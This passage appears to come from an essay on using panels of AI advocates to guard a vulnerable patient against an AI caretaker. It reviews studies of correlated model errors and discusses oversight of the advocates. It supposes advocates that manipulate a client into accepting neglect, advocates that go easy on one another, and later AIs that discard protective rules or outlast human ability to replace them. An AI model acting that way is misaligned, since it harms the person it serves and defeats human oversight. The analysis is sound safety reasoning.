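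A panel of models can contain much less independent judgment than its size suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one contradicted the other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would be expected. The nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. The figure for human annotators was 5.8, but the comparison favours them because the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 annotators had chosen.

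Newer models still tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time. If their errors were independent, two models would both be wrong in about 0.6% of cases. They were both wrong 7.7 times as often, in roughly 5% of cases, so when one model was wrong, another was also wrong about 60% of the time. If 60% of advocates' failures were common to all of them (β = 0.6), five advocates that each failed 10% of the time would all fail together about 6% of the time, which is not much better than having one.

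This is only a rough estimate, because choosing between two answers is a different task from noticing neglect, and five models might share fewer errors than two do. But overlap between pairs can also understate the danger. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or about 5%, whereas the overlap between pairs of models had predicted about 2%. Mistakes in the answer keys could explain some of the shared errors in both studies, since a wrong key marks every accurate model wrong.

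Choosing advocates from different model families may help less than expected. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models by reading their judgments from their internal activity. In one version of the test, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 if they belonged to the same family and 0.26 if they did not. But both models in a same-family pair accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for mixed pairs. In another version, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. Models that make many errors will often be wrong together by chance, so the advocates' accuracy matters as much as their variety.

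Hossain and colleagues found that mixing strong models with weaker ones made a panel's judgments more independent. Six leading models were equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small models raised this to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three strongest models, so the small models would be more useful for raising a concern than for deciding a case.

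For the same reason, the advocates should not need a majority to go to court. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark, tested 15 models on legal questions. Their majority vote was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. If most of the woman's advocates had to agree before suing, the one that had noticed the problem could be outvoted. Letting any of them sue would catch more neglect, as open standing could in Athens, but it would also bring more unfounded claims.

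Those claims would still have to go before a judge. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read official pages about hazardous chemicals and combined their answers by majority vote. They point out that the combining rule can also fail, and that adding models cannot reduce that risk. Suppose the woman's advocates all fail together 1% of the time, and an AI judge rejects 5% of the sound claims that reach it. She would lose about 6% of the time, and perfect advocates would only reduce that to 5%. An appeal to a judge with different training would probably help her more than a sixth advocate.

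Shared errors also tend to hurt the same people repeatedly. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants to interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms' decisions had been independent. Some were presumably poor candidates. But if one AI advocate rejects a person's complaint, the others may well reject it too.

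### Who watches the advocate?

An AI advocate can neglect the woman just as the caretaker can, so it seems to need an advocate of its own, which would need another, and so on. Advocates could instead check each other in a circle, as national human rights commissions do. Rewarding them for exposing each other's failures, as in Drexler's rivalry, might stop them from going easy on one another.

Another reply is that no guard has to be perfect. If a second advocate catches nine in ten of the first one's failures, and a third catches nine in ten of the rest, the remaining risk soon becomes small enough to accept. This works only if the advocates fail for different reasons, so the problem of an endless chain of guards is largely the common-cause problem again. The worst common cause would be indifference to humans shared by all AIs, because β would then be 1 and adding advocates would not help.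 Better design can reduce shared mistakes, but it cannot settle whether AIs would want to enforce human rights.

### An advocate that persuades its client

An advocate might find it easier to change the woman's mind than to win her case. If it persuades her that four hours of dialysis a week are enough, she will stop complaining and may even be grateful. Kapoor and colleagues warn that a platform agent could come to know its user as well as a close friend does, and influence the user by approving or disapproving of their choices. They expect an agent that works only for its user to avoid this. But even a loyal agent could mislead the woman if its training had rewarded it for keeping clients satisfied.

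Client satisfaction would therefore be a poor measure of an advocate's work, as it is for nursing home ombudsmen. The client's health and the treatment she received would be better measures. A separate system could also record what she wanted before the advocate advised her, so that others could see whether her wishes later moved towards what suited the caretaker.

These precautions should not stop an advocate from giving unwelcome advice. A good lawyer sometimes tells a client to drop a hopeless claim, and the client may be better off for it. Such advice is acceptable if it is honest, but the woman may be unable to judge whether it is. A second advocate could review it, if the two did not share a bias.

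### Rules that later systems may ignore

The advocates that people design now would soon be obsolete, and later AIs might replace them or repeal the rules that protect them. In 1845, Missouri's legislature similarly took away some of the help it had given people suing for their freedom. Rules can also become useless without anyone repealing them. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that laws written for people may not be adequate for AI systems of superhuman intellect, speed or scale. Three days to hand over records is a short deadline for a nursing home, but an AI caretaker that could change the treatment of a million patients in a second could do a great deal of harm in that time.

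Nobody can be sure of binding later systems, but starting early could still help. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the economy in which new technologies emerge tends to shape them. They use this to explain why the big platforms are likely to control AI agents, but the same tendency could also favour advocates. If hospitals and courts had given advocates access to their records for years, someone would have to decide to shut them out, and others might object. Kulveit also thinks personal representatives would partly help, but that people need "something like a state, aligned with empowering its citizens" as well.

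The best reason to start early is that people can still test advocates and replace the bad ones. The studies of shared errors all needed someone to supply the right answers. People can still do that for advocates, for instance by inventing medical records with hidden signs of neglect and counting how often each advocate misses a sign and how often they all miss the same one. People will not be able to measure either figure once they can no longer tell whether a patient has been neglected.

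Real wards could benefit from such tests. Few courts regularly send anyone to see adults under guardianship. AI advocates could read the guardians' reports and suggest whom a human visitor should see first. The visitors should also see some people chosen at random, to find cases that all the advocates missed. Courts could drop an advocate that performed badly and choose a replacement that catches cases the others miss.

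Passing such tests would not show that an advocate would stay loyal once humans could no longer replace it, but people could require each new generation of advocates to pass new tests before it takes over from the last. If people can no longer tell a good advocate from a bad one, they should not give the caretaker any more power until they can.
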